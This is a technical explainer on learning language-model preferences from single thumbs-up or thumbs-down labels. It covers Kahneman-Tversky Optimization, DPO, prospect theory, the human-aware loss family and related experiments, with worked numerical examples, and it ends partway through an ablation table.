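# Preference learning from unpaired and binary feedback: KTO and related methods

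## What it means to learn from single labelled answers

Learning from unpaired feedback means training a language model on single answers, each labelled good or bad. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). In the last stage, which is where unpaired feedback is used, they adjust the model using judgements about existing answers. The standard method uses paired feedback, in which a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. With unpaired feedback, each answer is labelled on its own, as when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply.

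The case for learning from single labelled answers is mostly that they are easier to get than comparisons. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed the best-known method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, on the grounds that good-or-bad labels are cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, argue the same for records made of a prompt, a response and human feedback. The claim is plausible, because somebody who rates a chatbot's reply was going to read it anyway, while a comparison needs a second answer and a person willing to read both.

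### Two kinds of record

Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the data that the company's training library TRL accepts, uses the toy prompt "The sky is". A paired record for that prompt looks like this:

```
{"prompt": "The sky is", "chosen": " blue.", "rejected": " green."}
```

An unpaired record has one continuation and a true-or-false label:

```
{"prompt": "The sky is", "completion": " blue.", "label": True}
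```

An answer with the label True is a desirable example, and one with the label False is an undesirable example.

User ratings are one source of such labels. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons of deployed chatbots, but its experiments use labels derived from a public dataset of scored answers, where a helpfulness score of 5 became a thumbs-up and any lower score a thumbs-down. A moderator who approves or removes an answer also produces this kind of label, and so does a program that runs tests. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) trains models on LeetCode programming exercises, where the natural score for an answer is the share of test cases it passes. A rule such as "all tests must pass" turns that share into a label of good or bad.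 Labels on separate reasoning steps can also be combined into one label for the whole answer, if a single wrong step is enough to make it undesirable.

Anyone with pairs can split them into single labels by marking the preferred answer as desirable and the other as undesirable. In an example from Hugging Face's *Data Utilities*, two pairs become four rows. The software described in Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* does this automatically when it receives paired data. But the rater only compared the two answers and may not think the preferred one is good. If the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the answers are 101 and 12, a rater may well prefer 101 because it is closer to 102, and the split then labels 101 as desirable. Hugging Face warns that both answers in a pair can be good, or both bad, and advises checking each one against an absolute rating first. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this way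 of splitting pairs a "naive assumption", though they use it in most of their experiments.

Single labelled answers cannot in general be converted into preference pairs, and the library's conversion table lists this conversion as "N/A". A pair needs two answers to the same prompt, so a good answer about the sky cannot be paired with a bad answer about the sun. If every prompt in a log has only one answer, no pairs can be formed. Where a log contains both a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, they can be paired. Two good answers to the same prompt don't form a preference pair, because their labels don't show which is better.

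### The policy, the reference model and the distance between them

Write x for a prompt and y for an answer. The model in training is the policy, π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces the whole of y after x. (A language model writes one token, or word piece, at a time, so this is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in y.) A second copy of the model, normally frozen at the point where preference training begins, is the reference model, π_ref. The log-ratio compares the two on a single answer:

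r(x,y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

The log-ratio is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. If the reference model gives an answer probability 0.10 and the policy gives it 0.20, the log-ratio is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the policy gives it 0.05 instead, the log-ratio is about −0.69. The two models are identical at the first step of training, so every log-ratio is zero. The implied reward is the log-ratio multiplied by a positive constant β.

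The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the policy as a whole has moved on a prompt. It is the average log-ratio over the answers that the policy itself produces:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x,y)

The log-ratio for a single answer can be negative, but the average under the policy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probability to every answer.

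Now let R(x,y) be the true reward, a number for how good the answer really is, which nobody observes directly. The usual aim of preference training is to make the following as large as possible, on average over prompts:

average of R(x,y) over the policy's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalizes drift, and a larger β strengthens the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

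### What a pair makes possible

To learn from comparisons one needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

probability that y₁ beats y₂ = σ(R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone prefers the answer with the higher reward is 0.73 when the rewards differ by 1 and 0.95 when they differ by 3. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a probability of 0.5. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 101 and 100.

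The older method fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, avoids both steps by using the known closed form of the policy that maximises the penalised objective.

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by Z(x) so that the results add up to one. Z(x), the partition function, is a sum over every possible answer, and therefore depends on the prompt and on no answer in particular. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the equation on which everything else here turns:

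R(x,y) = β · r(x,y) + β · log Z(x)

Here r is the log-ratio of the optimal policy. So the implied reward, β · r(x,y), equals the true reward up to a term that is the same for all answers to one prompt. Subtract the equation for one answer from the equation for another and that term drops out. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry model, and the result is the DPO loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

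L_DPO = −log σ(β · r(x,y_w) − β · r(x,y_l))

The vanished term does not matter for this objective. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The general level of reward on a prompt therefore cannot be inferred from a pair, but the optimal policy does not depend on it.

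Because the loss does not depend on the level of the two probabilities, both answers can become less likely while their ratio moves the right way, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.01. The log-ratios are −0.69 and −2.30, and with β = 0.5 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37, although the policy is now half as likely to give the answer the rater liked. Matrenok and colleagues raise a related problem, which is that the loss still pushes one answer down when both are better than what the policy currently writes. An absolute label carries information that a comparison discards, but that information is hard to use.

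### What goes wrong with one answer

Turn the equation around and it gives the implied reward that a single answer ought to end up with:

β · r(x,y) = R(x,y) − β · log Z(x)

With only one answer, there is no second reward to subtract, so the Z term does not cancel. For example, suppose β = 0.5 and two prompts each have only two possible answers, a good one with true reward 1 and a bad one with true reward 0. The reference model gives the good answer 90% of the time on the easy prompt and 10% of the time on the hard one. Since exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39, Z is 0.9 × 7.39 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.75 on the easy prompt and 0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.64 on the hard one. β · log Z is therefore 0.95 on the easy prompt and 0.25 on the hard one.

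| Prompt | Answer | True reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | good | 1 | 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Easy | bad | 0 | 0.10 | 0.015 | −1.91 | −0.95 |
| Hard | good | 1 | 0.10 | 0.451 | 1.51 | 0.75 |
| Hard | bad | 0 | 0.90 | 0.549 | −0.49 | −0.25 |

The two prompts are equivalent for a method trained on pairs. The true gap in implied reward is 1.00 on both, and DPO can be trained toward it without a value for Z. A method trained on single answers gets the same label, "good", for the good answer to each prompt, but the correct target is 0.05 on the easy prompt and 0.75 on the hard one. The easy prompt's target is smaller because its good answer already has probability 0.90, which leaves almost no room to rise.

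In the table, good answers have implied rewards above zero and bad ones below, but this separation depends on every good answer being equally good. Consider a third prompt with an excellent answer (reward 1, reference probability 0.80), a decent one (0.6 and 0.15) and a bad one (0 and 0.05). A rater who gives a thumbs-up to anything above 0.5 approves of the decent answer. But Z is 6.46 and β · log Z is 0.93, so the decent answer's implied reward should be 0.6 − 0.93 = −0.33. The optimal policy cuts its probability roughly in half, to 0.08, because the reference model mostly produces a better answer already. This approved answer's implied reward is also lower than the −0.25 of the bad answer on the hard prompt, so no single cut-off can separate approved from disapproved answers across all prompts.

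One could reply that the label simply is the reward, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and that finer shades of quality are none of the method's business. Zero then does separate the two classes on every prompt. The size of the targets remains unknown, however. With rewards of 1 and 0 the partition function reduces to

Z(x) = 1 + p · (exp(1/β) − 1)

where p is the share of the reference model's answers to that prompt that are good. A log with one rated answer per prompt does not contain p. Finding it would take several more answers to each prompt and a label for every one of them, which is just the expense that single labels were supposed to avoid.

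Estimating Z(x) is far harder with graded rewards. Matrenok and colleagues rewrite Z(x) as the average of exp(R/β) over answers sampled from the reference model. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's contribution by e^10, or about 22,000, so a few very rare, very good answers dominate the average. They calculate that a usable estimate would need about 10^40 samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution.

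So methods for unpaired feedback replace β · log Z(x) with a baseline that is easier to compute, and measure an answer's log-ratio or implied reward against it. Leaving the term out amounts to choosing a baseline of zero.

The choice of baseline determines how strongly each label changes an answer's score during training. In DPO, the gradients on the preferred and rejected answers' scores are equal and opposite, so they sum to zero. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that losses which score each answer separately generally lack this balance, so they can raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together. The simplest such loss is −log σ(β · r − b) for a desirable answer and −log σ(b − β · r) for an undesirable one, where b is the baseline. At the start of training, β · r is zero, so a baseline of 0 gives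 both labels a gradient of magnitude 0.50 with respect to β · r. A baseline of 2 gives 0.88 for the desirable answer and 0.12 for the undesirable one, and a baseline of −2 swaps these values.

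## Prospect theory and the family of human-aware losses

Measuring outcomes against a baseline is also the central idea of prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the theory to describe a family of training losses, which they call human-aware losses (HALOs). The family includes DPO, which was not designed with psychology in mind, and KTO, which they designed to be a HALO.

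### How people value gains and losses

Suppose a gamble pays $100 with probability 0.8 and costs $100 with probability 0.2. Its expected value is $60, so someone who cared only about the average would not trade it for any smaller guaranteed sum. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) use this example in *Humanline* and note that most people would accept far less. Prospect theory explains the difference with two functions.

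The value function turns an outcome z into a felt value, relative to a reference point z₀ (often whatever the person has now):

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z ≥ z₀

v(z) = −λ · (z₀ − z)^α if z < z₀

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated a median α of 0.88 and a median λ of 2.25. With z₀ at zero, a gain of $100 then has a felt value of 100^0.88, or 57.5, and a loss of $100 has a felt value of −2.25 × 57.5, or −129.5. The larger weight on losses, λ, is called loss aversion. Because α is below 1, each further dollar counts for a little less, so $200 has a felt value of 105.9 instead of 115. If we weight the felt values of the $100 gain and loss by their probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, and add them, the gamble has a felt value of 20.1, about the same as $30 for certain. The value function alone therefore makes the gamble worth about half its expected value of $60.

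The weighting function replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With those values, the 80% chance of winning gets a weight of 0.61 and the 20% chance of losing gets 0.26. The felt value of the gamble drops to 1.7, and a person with the median parameters would swap it for about $2.

When a gamble has several possible gains, the function applies to cumulative probabilities. If the example instead pays $50 with probability 0.6 and $100 with probability 0.2, the chance of winning at least $100 is 0.2. This has a weight of 0.26, so the $100 prize gets more weight than its probability. The chance of winning at least $50 is 0.8, which has a weight of 0.61. The $50 prize gets the difference between the two weights, 0.35, which is much less than its probability of 0.6.

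These parameters come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and lists of sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. Their median price for a 5% chance of $100 was $14, and for a 95% chance it was $78. To accept an even bet that risked $100, they required a median prize of $202. The sample was small, but later research has supported loss aversion reasonably well. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. At that mean, the loss of $100 would have a subjective value of −112 instead of −129.5.

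### What makes a loss human-aware

To carry this over to language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues replace dollars with the log-ratio. A positive log-ratio is a gain and a negative one is a loss. They leave the weighting function out, because a person reading one reply never sees the full distribution of replies that the model could have given. What remains is a value function applied to a gain or loss:

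loss = average over the data of a · v(s(x,y) − baseline) + C

where s(x,y) = l(y) · r(x,y), and the baseline is the average of s(x,y′) over answers y′ drawn from a distribution Q

| Part | Condition in the definition | Choice that gives DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, s | The log-ratio times a positive factor l(y) | l = β, so s is the implied reward |
| Baseline | The average outcome over a distribution Q, which may depend on the prompt | Q puts all its weight on the rejected answer |
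| Value function, v | Never decreasing, and concave above zero | log σ |
| Sign, a | +1 or −1 for each example | −1 |
| Constant, C | Any number that depends only on the data | 0 |

The sign decides whether training pushes the answer's value up or down. Because v is concave above zero, an additional gain counts for less the further the answer already is above its baseline. The definition doesn't require loss aversion, nor does it require v to be convex below zero, as it is in Kahneman and Tversky's theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues drop the convexity requirement because a minority of people avoid risk in losses as well as in gains. The definition therefore covers a broad family of losses, including some that lack much of what makes prospect theory distinctive.

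DPO fits the definition even though its examples are pairs and the definition covers single answers. The proof treats the rejected answer y_l as part of the prompt. This addition leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged but lets the baseline depend on y_l. Substituting the choices in the table's last column then gives the DPO loss.

Seen this way, DPO has loss aversion built in. If the preferred answer is level with its baseline, its value is log σ(0), or −0.69. Moving one unit above the baseline raises the value by 0.38, to −0.31, while moving one unit below lowers it by 0.62, to −1.31. This asymmetry comes from using the logarithm of a probability as the objective, not from an attempt to imitate people.

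The same paper offers a proof for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for preference training. PPO takes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and multiplies it by an "advantage", which measures how much better than expected the token turned out. It also clips the ratio, so that moving a token's probability past a certain point brings no further gain. The old policy serves as the reference model, and Q mixes the two models in proportions that make the baseline zero. For a token with a positive advantage, the value function is then min(e^z, 1 + ε), where ε sets the clipping point.

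The proof shows only that this function never decreases. The definition also requires the function to be concave above zero, but e^z is convex until the clip makes it constant. PPO therefore belongs to the family only if we drop the concavity condition. The appendix containing the proof omits that condition when it restates the definition.

Conditional SFT is one of two older methods that fall outside even the looser version. Developers put a "good" or "bad" marker next to each answer during training, then supply the "good" marker when the model is in use. The loss is −log π(y|x), with the marker included. Rewriting log π(y|x) as a log-ratio minus a baseline requires a baseline of −log π_ref(y|x). If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their baselines are 0.11 and 2.30. A human-aware loss has one baseline per prompt, so the rewriting works only if the reference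 model gives every answer the same probability.

The other is Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), which adds an imitation term to this loss on pairs:

max(0, δ − log(π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)))

Here δ is the margin by which the preferred answer should lead. SLiC resembles DPO, except that its comparison contains no reference model. When the same model is both policy and reference, every log-ratio is zero, so the DPO loss is log 2 for any model. (The published proof gives this constant as 0, but any constant would suffice for the argument.) The SLiC term still varies with the model. With δ = 1, it is 0.31 for a model that gives the preferred and rejected answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and 1.69 for a model that gives them 0.1 and 0.2.

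### Does membership in the family explain better results?

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two members of the family, DPO and a simplified PPO, with the two non-members. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. All methods used the same mixture of three public preference datasets and the same settings, except those specific to one loss. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answer with the dataset answer that would have been the SFT target, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. People had written many of those targets, so a 50% win rate was hard to reach.

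The simplified PPO bears directly on unpaired feedback. Ordinary PPO samples new answers during training and scores them with a learned reward model. The simplified version instead trained on the fixed answers in the dataset, with a reward of +1 for each preferred answer and −1 for each rejected one. It never updated the reference model, and to compensate, it clipped more loosely, letting each token's probability ratio range from 0.25 to 4.

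At every size, the two human-aware losses matched or beat the two other losses. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The only models that large were Llama-13B and Llama-30B, so all the significant evidence comes from one model family. Only those two models reached a 50% win rate, and only when trained with DPO or offline PPO. Up to 7 billion parameters, preference training of any kind added almost nothing to SFT, so comparisons at those sizes provide little evidence about which loss is better.

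This does not show that membership causes the gain, because there are only two losses on each side and they differ in several ways at once. Conditional SFT trains the model to imitate bad answers after a "bad" marker, whereas DPO and offline PPO both lower the probability of bad answers. SLiC and DPO are a closer match, but SLiC stops increasing the margin once it reaches δ, and it has the extra imitation term. The experiment also used a modified version of SLiC, with SFT data in place of samples from the reference model. Any of these differences could explain a lower win rate without reference to prospect theory.

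A better test would change one component and keep the rest fixed, and one of the KTO ablations comes close to this. It replaces KTO's curved value function v with a straight line, which keeps the loss in the family because the line never decreases and counts as concave. Yet the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 6.1, well below the 46.3 of the SFT model it started from. Belonging to the family is therefore not enough for good performance, and the choice of v within it can matter more than membership. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the question difficult to answer and do not claim that human-aware losses are better as a class.

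The offline PPO result is more useful. Offline PPO performed as well as DPO on six of seven models, falling significantly behind only on Llama-30B, though it was sensitive to its settings. Its loss uses only a +1 or −1 for each answer, the same information as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and never compares two answers to a prompt. The data still came from pairs, so every prompt had one answer of each kind, but on those six models the loss didn't need to compare them to match DPO. That success led to KTO.

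### Putting the weighting function back

Liu and colleagues, including two people who worked on KTO, returned to the part of prospect theory that the 2024 work had set aside to explain why online training usually beats offline training. In online training, the policy keeps producing new answers, which a reward model or a program scores. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, often from another model, and is cheaper and more stable.

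Their explanation starts from what a person believes the model might produce. If people distort probabilities as the weighting function describes, the ideal training data would follow those distorted probabilities. The policy's own samples follow the undistorted probabilities, but answers from a different model can be much further from the ideal. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in a person's expected utility is at most the largest absolute value of v times √(2 · KL), where KL is the divergence between the perceived distribution and the one that supplied the data. Because this is only an upper bound, a large divergence doesn't guarantee a large error, so the proof doesn't establish that offline data must do worse.

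The next part of the argument concerns clipping. For a long answer with a tiny probability p, the decision weight is roughly p^γ, which factors into a product over tokens. One can therefore imitate human perception one token at a time, by rejecting any token whose probability ratio, policy over reference, falls below a random threshold with a distribution that depends on γ. Liu and colleagues add a second threshold for the inverse ratio and show that, as the randomness shrinks to zero, the surviving tokens are exactly those whose ratio lies within a fixed range. PPO and its successor GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each answer against others to the same prompt, both clip to such a range, so on this view both imitate human perception.

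The proof shows only that clipping is a limiting case of a procedure inspired by prospect theory. To turn the random threshold into a fixed one, it sends the parameter corresponding to γ to infinity, outside the range of 0 to 1 that describes most people. The developer can choose any clipping range, and the choice isn't based on measurements of people.

The practical proposal is simple and doesn't depend on the theory. It makes two changes to any loss that uses a reference model:

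- **Syncing.** Every k steps, copy the policy's weights into the reference model. The copy happens after the loss calculation and before the update, so the reference model is always at least one step behind.
- **Clipping.** Limit every token's probability ratio to a fixed range before it enters the loss. The default range runs from 0.22 to 4.48, or −1.5 to 1.5 in nats. Tokens outside it contribute no gradient.

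Syncing departs from the setup described so far, in which the reference model stays frozen. The log-ratio now measures how far the policy has moved since the last copy, so it no longer keeps the policy close to its starting point.

Liu and colleagues tested the changes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three losses. For the online runs, they used the same prompts as in the offline data, sampled eight answers to each from the policy, and kept the best and worst according to a reward model. For KTO, they then split these pairs into individually labelled answers. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, a standard set of instructions. The win rates below are corrected for length because model judges tend to favour longer answers.

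| Loss | Offline | Offline with both changes | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |

Online training was 1.3 to 1.6 times as good as offline training, and the two changes closed that gap for all three losses. For GRPO, this took less than a sixth of the online training time. The win rates are less favorable without the length correction, especially for KTO, where the changes raised the win rate only from 14.1% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% for online KTO. The average answer had become about 15% shorter, so most of KTO's measured improvement depends on how length is adjusted for.

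The ablation fits poorly with the perceptual explanation, because syncing produced most of the improvement, while clipping is the change derived from the weighting function. Without syncing, the model did as badly as with plain offline training, though clipping was still necessary to close the rest of the gap. The argument for syncing is that people's standards move as the model improves, which concerns the baseline. The order of operations also matters, since an earlier method that copies the weights after the update did much worse, even at its best setting.

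Neither change makes up for poor data. Liu and colleagues sorted the offline answers by their average log-probability per token under the starting model. Training on the lowest quarter, where the average ranged from −1.03 to −0.36, gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. The source of the answers also mattered. When they trained the larger Gemma-2-27B with DPO on answers from Llama-3-8B, the changes raised the length-corrected win rate from 48.6% to 56.3%, still well below the 66.5% from online training. With answers from Gemma-2-9B, the changes raised the win rate from 56.6% to 67.5%, closing the gap with online training.

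The whole theory assumes that people misjudge the probability of text the same way they misjudge the probability of winning money. Liu and colleagues did not test this assumption. They list it as a limitation and say that measuring such perceptions over the enormous range of possible answers is intractable. Students in the original experiments saw explicit probabilities on a screen, such as "25% chance to win $150", but chatbot users don't see the probability of a reply.

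Liu and colleagues' own results on mathematics suggest a plainer explanation, that the two changes, a recent reference model and a limit on extreme ratios, simply keep training stable when the data are old. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems where a program checks the final answer, and collected new samples 64 times less often than in the online run. Ordinary GRPO got significantly worse. With the two changes, it matched the online run's 59.3% accuracy, provided they synced the reference model every 12 to 24 steps. Syncing at every step made training collapse. No human judgement enters into these rewards, so it is hard to see what perceptual bias the method could be matching, although Liu and colleagues reply that mathematical reasoning is still written in human language.

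## The KTO loss, term by term

After the success of offline PPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept its good-or-bad labels and took the shape of a new loss from prospect theory. The result, KTO, gives each example one of two losses:

desirable: λ_D · (1 − σ(β · (r(x,y) − z0)))

undesirable: λ_U · σ(β · (r(x,y) − z0))

Training lowers the average of these losses over the data. The loss on a desirable answer falls as its log-ratio r rises above the baseline z0, and the loss on an undesirable answer falls as its log-ratio drops below z0. β scales the distance from the baseline, and λ_D and λ_U weight the desirable and undesirable examples. The loss on one example stays between 0 and the example's weight, however extreme the log-ratio.

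The original paper writes the same loss as λ_y − v(x,y), where v is the value of the answer and λ_y is λ_D or λ_U, depending on the label. The leading λ_y only keeps the loss from going negative. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) uses the compact form above. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the KTO formula unchanged for the part of its loss that applies to complete outputs.

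### One training step

Take a prompt with a desirable answer, and set β to 0.1 and both weights to 1.

1. The policy and the reference model each read the prompt and the answer and return a probability for every token of the answer. Neither model writes anything. The logarithms add up to, say, −94 for the policy and −100 for the reference model.
2. The log-ratio is therefore 6 nats. KTO does not divide it by the number of tokens.
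3. The software estimates z0, the KL divergence between the two models, by matching prompts in the batch with the wrong answers. Suppose it gets 2. The answer is then 4 nats above the baseline.
4. Multiplying by β gives 0.4, which the logistic function turns into 0.599.
5. The loss is 1 − 0.599 = 0.401, times λ_D.
6. The optimizer adjusts the policy to reduce the average loss of the batch, which for this example means making the answer likelier. The reference model stays as it was.

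An undesirable answer in the same batch with a log-ratio of −8 is 10 nats below the baseline. Its loss is σ(−1), or 0.269, and the update makes the answer even less likely.

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer an intuition for subtracting z0. Suppose the policy raises the desirable answer's log-ratio from 6 to 10, but also raises the log-ratios of all its other outputs by the same amount, so that z0 goes from 2 to 6. The answer is still 4 nats above the baseline, so its loss is unchanged. To reduce the loss, the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good answer from its other outputs. This intuition fits the value of the loss better than the update, because the software treats z0 as a constant when it computes gradients. A larger z0 changes how strongly each example counts, but no term in the update pulls the policy directly back toward the reference model.

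### From a power function to a logistic one

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced Tversky and Kahneman's power function because its exponent made training numerically unstable. They chose the logistic function, which is also concave for gains and convex for losses.

The trouble with the power function is its slope near zero. With the median exponent of 0.88, the slope for a gain of z is 0.88 · z^(−0.12), which grows without limit as z approaches zero. Training starts at that point, with every log-ratio and the baseline at zero. The logistic function is also steepest at zero, but its slope there is finite.

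Replacing the power function with the logistic function fixed the numerics, but it also changed the shape of the value curve. Between 4 and 40 nats above the reference point, the power function's slope falls from 0.75 to 0.57, a loss of only about a quarter. With β = 0.1, the logistic function loses 93% of its slope over the same range. The felt value of money in prospect theory therefore keeps rising almost linearly, whereas the value of an answer in KTO levels off. Much of what people say in KTO's favour depends on this levelling off, which comes from the logistic function and not from Kahneman and Tversky.

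### The gradient fades at both ends

Write u for β · (r(x,y) − z0). The derivative of σ(u) is σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)), and u changes with the log-ratio at the rate β. The log-ratio depends on the policy's parameters only through log π(y|x). The chain rule then gives:

gradient, desirable = −λ_D · β · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)) · ∇log π(y|x)

gradient, undesirable = +λ_U · β · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)) · ∇log π(y|x)

The last factor, ∇log π(y|x), is the direction that makes the answer more likely, which SFT also follows. KTO is therefore SFT on the desirable answers and SFT in reverse on the undesirable ones, with each answer weighted by λβσ(1 − σ). An experiment using only desirable answers supports this. With β = 0.01, the weights are nearly equal across answers, and the KTO model scored 1.5 on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, compared with 1.0 for SFT on the same data. With β = 0.1, KTO scored 12.5.

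The weight is largest at the baseline, where σ(1 − σ) is 0.25. For the answer from the training step above, which is 4 nats above the baseline, σ(1 − σ) is 0.599 × 0.401 = 0.24, close to the maximum. For a desirable answer 40 nats below the baseline, u is −4, and σ(u) and σ(1 − σ) are both about 0.018. This answer counts for roughly a fourteenth as much as the first, although the policy fits its label far worse.

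Log-ratios add up over tokens, so a 400-token answer's log-ratio falls by 40 nats if each token becomes about 10% less likely. Long answers therefore leave the steep part of the curve sooner than short ones.

Ethayarajh and colleagues state in a proposition that an answer's contribution to the gradient goes to zero as its distance from the baseline goes to plus or minus infinity, provided that ∇log π(y|x) stays bounded. This is harmless for a desirable answer far above the baseline, since the policy has little left to learn from it. The effect is more debatable far below the baseline. If a user accidentally clicks thumbs-up on a reply full of errors, the policy learns from other examples to avoid such errors, the reply's log-ratio drops, and the click soon has almost no influence. The thumbs-up on a correct but unusual proof loses influence just as fast if training on a thousand routine answers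 lowers the proof's log-ratio. The loss does not distinguish between the two cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that KTO may underfit when the data are complex. They suggest a lower β and more passes over the data.

Both readings need a qualification, because the weight depends on how far training has moved an answer's probability, not on how improbable the answer is. If both models give an answer a log-probability of −500, its log-ratio is zero and it gets the full weight. So at the first training step KTO ignores no examples, and a wrong label counts as much as a right one. KTO starts to filter out an example only after other examples have moved the answer's probability in the direction opposite to its label.

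### Flipped labels and divided raters

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, supply a more exact version of the noise argument. They study losses ℓ for which ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) is the same number for every u. KTO's loss qualifies when both weights are 1, because (1 − σ(u)) + (1 − σ(−u)) = 1. If raters flip a share ε of the labels at random, the expected loss on an answer is:

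(1 − ε) · ℓ(u) + ε · ℓ(−u) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(u) + ε

With the baseline held fixed, label flips only scale down the loss and add a constant, so the same policy minimizes it as long as ε is below one half. The more common loss −log σ(u) lacks this property. Its values at u and −u sum to 1.39 when u = 0 and to 4.04 when u = 4, so a policy that confidently disagrees with a wrong label incurs a large loss.

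Nishimori and colleagues prove their result for pairs. Swapping the two answers in a pair also swaps the label, which lets the proof cover raters who err more often in one direction. A single answer can't be swapped this way, so the argument for KTO works only if good and bad labels flip at the same rate and have equal weights.

The same symmetry is a drawback when raters disagree for good reasons. Suppose 70% of them approve of an answer and 30% do not. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.7 · (1 − σ(u)) + 0.3 · σ(u), or 0.7 − 0.4 · σ(u), which keeps falling as u grows. KTO therefore pushes the answer's probability up as if every rater had approved, but with a gradient 40% as large. With −log σ as the loss, the minimum is at σ(u) = 0.7, where the answer's log-ratio is 8.5 nats above the baseline if β is 0.1.

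The KTO loss determines in which direction and how strongly to push each answer's implied reward, but it does not set the finite target that the penalized objective calls for. The final reward depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that favoring the majority's preferences, as KTO does here, conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### What happens when the curve changes

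The most direct evidence for the logistic shape comes from replacing it with other functions. The table gives the slope of four value functions for a desirable answer, with β = 0.1. A higher slope pushes the model more strongly toward that answer.

| Distance from baseline | Logistic (KTO) | Concave, log σ(u) | Convex, −log σ(−u) | Straight line, u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nats below | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 |
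| 20 nats below | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 |
| At the baseline | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 20 nats above | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 40 nats above | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |

The concave function gives the most weight to desirable answers furthest below the baseline, which get almost no weight under KTO. The convex function gives the most weight to those already well above the baseline. The linear function gives all desirable answers the same weight, wherever they fall relative to the baseline.

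Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the concave function and the straight line on Zephyr-β-SFT, a model derived from Mistral-7B. They trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers, after splitting the preference pairs into individually labeled answers. They also tried KTO without a reference model. The table below shows scores on GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the multilingual question-answering test TydiQA, and AlpacaEval 2 (win rate).

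| Version | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model before training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
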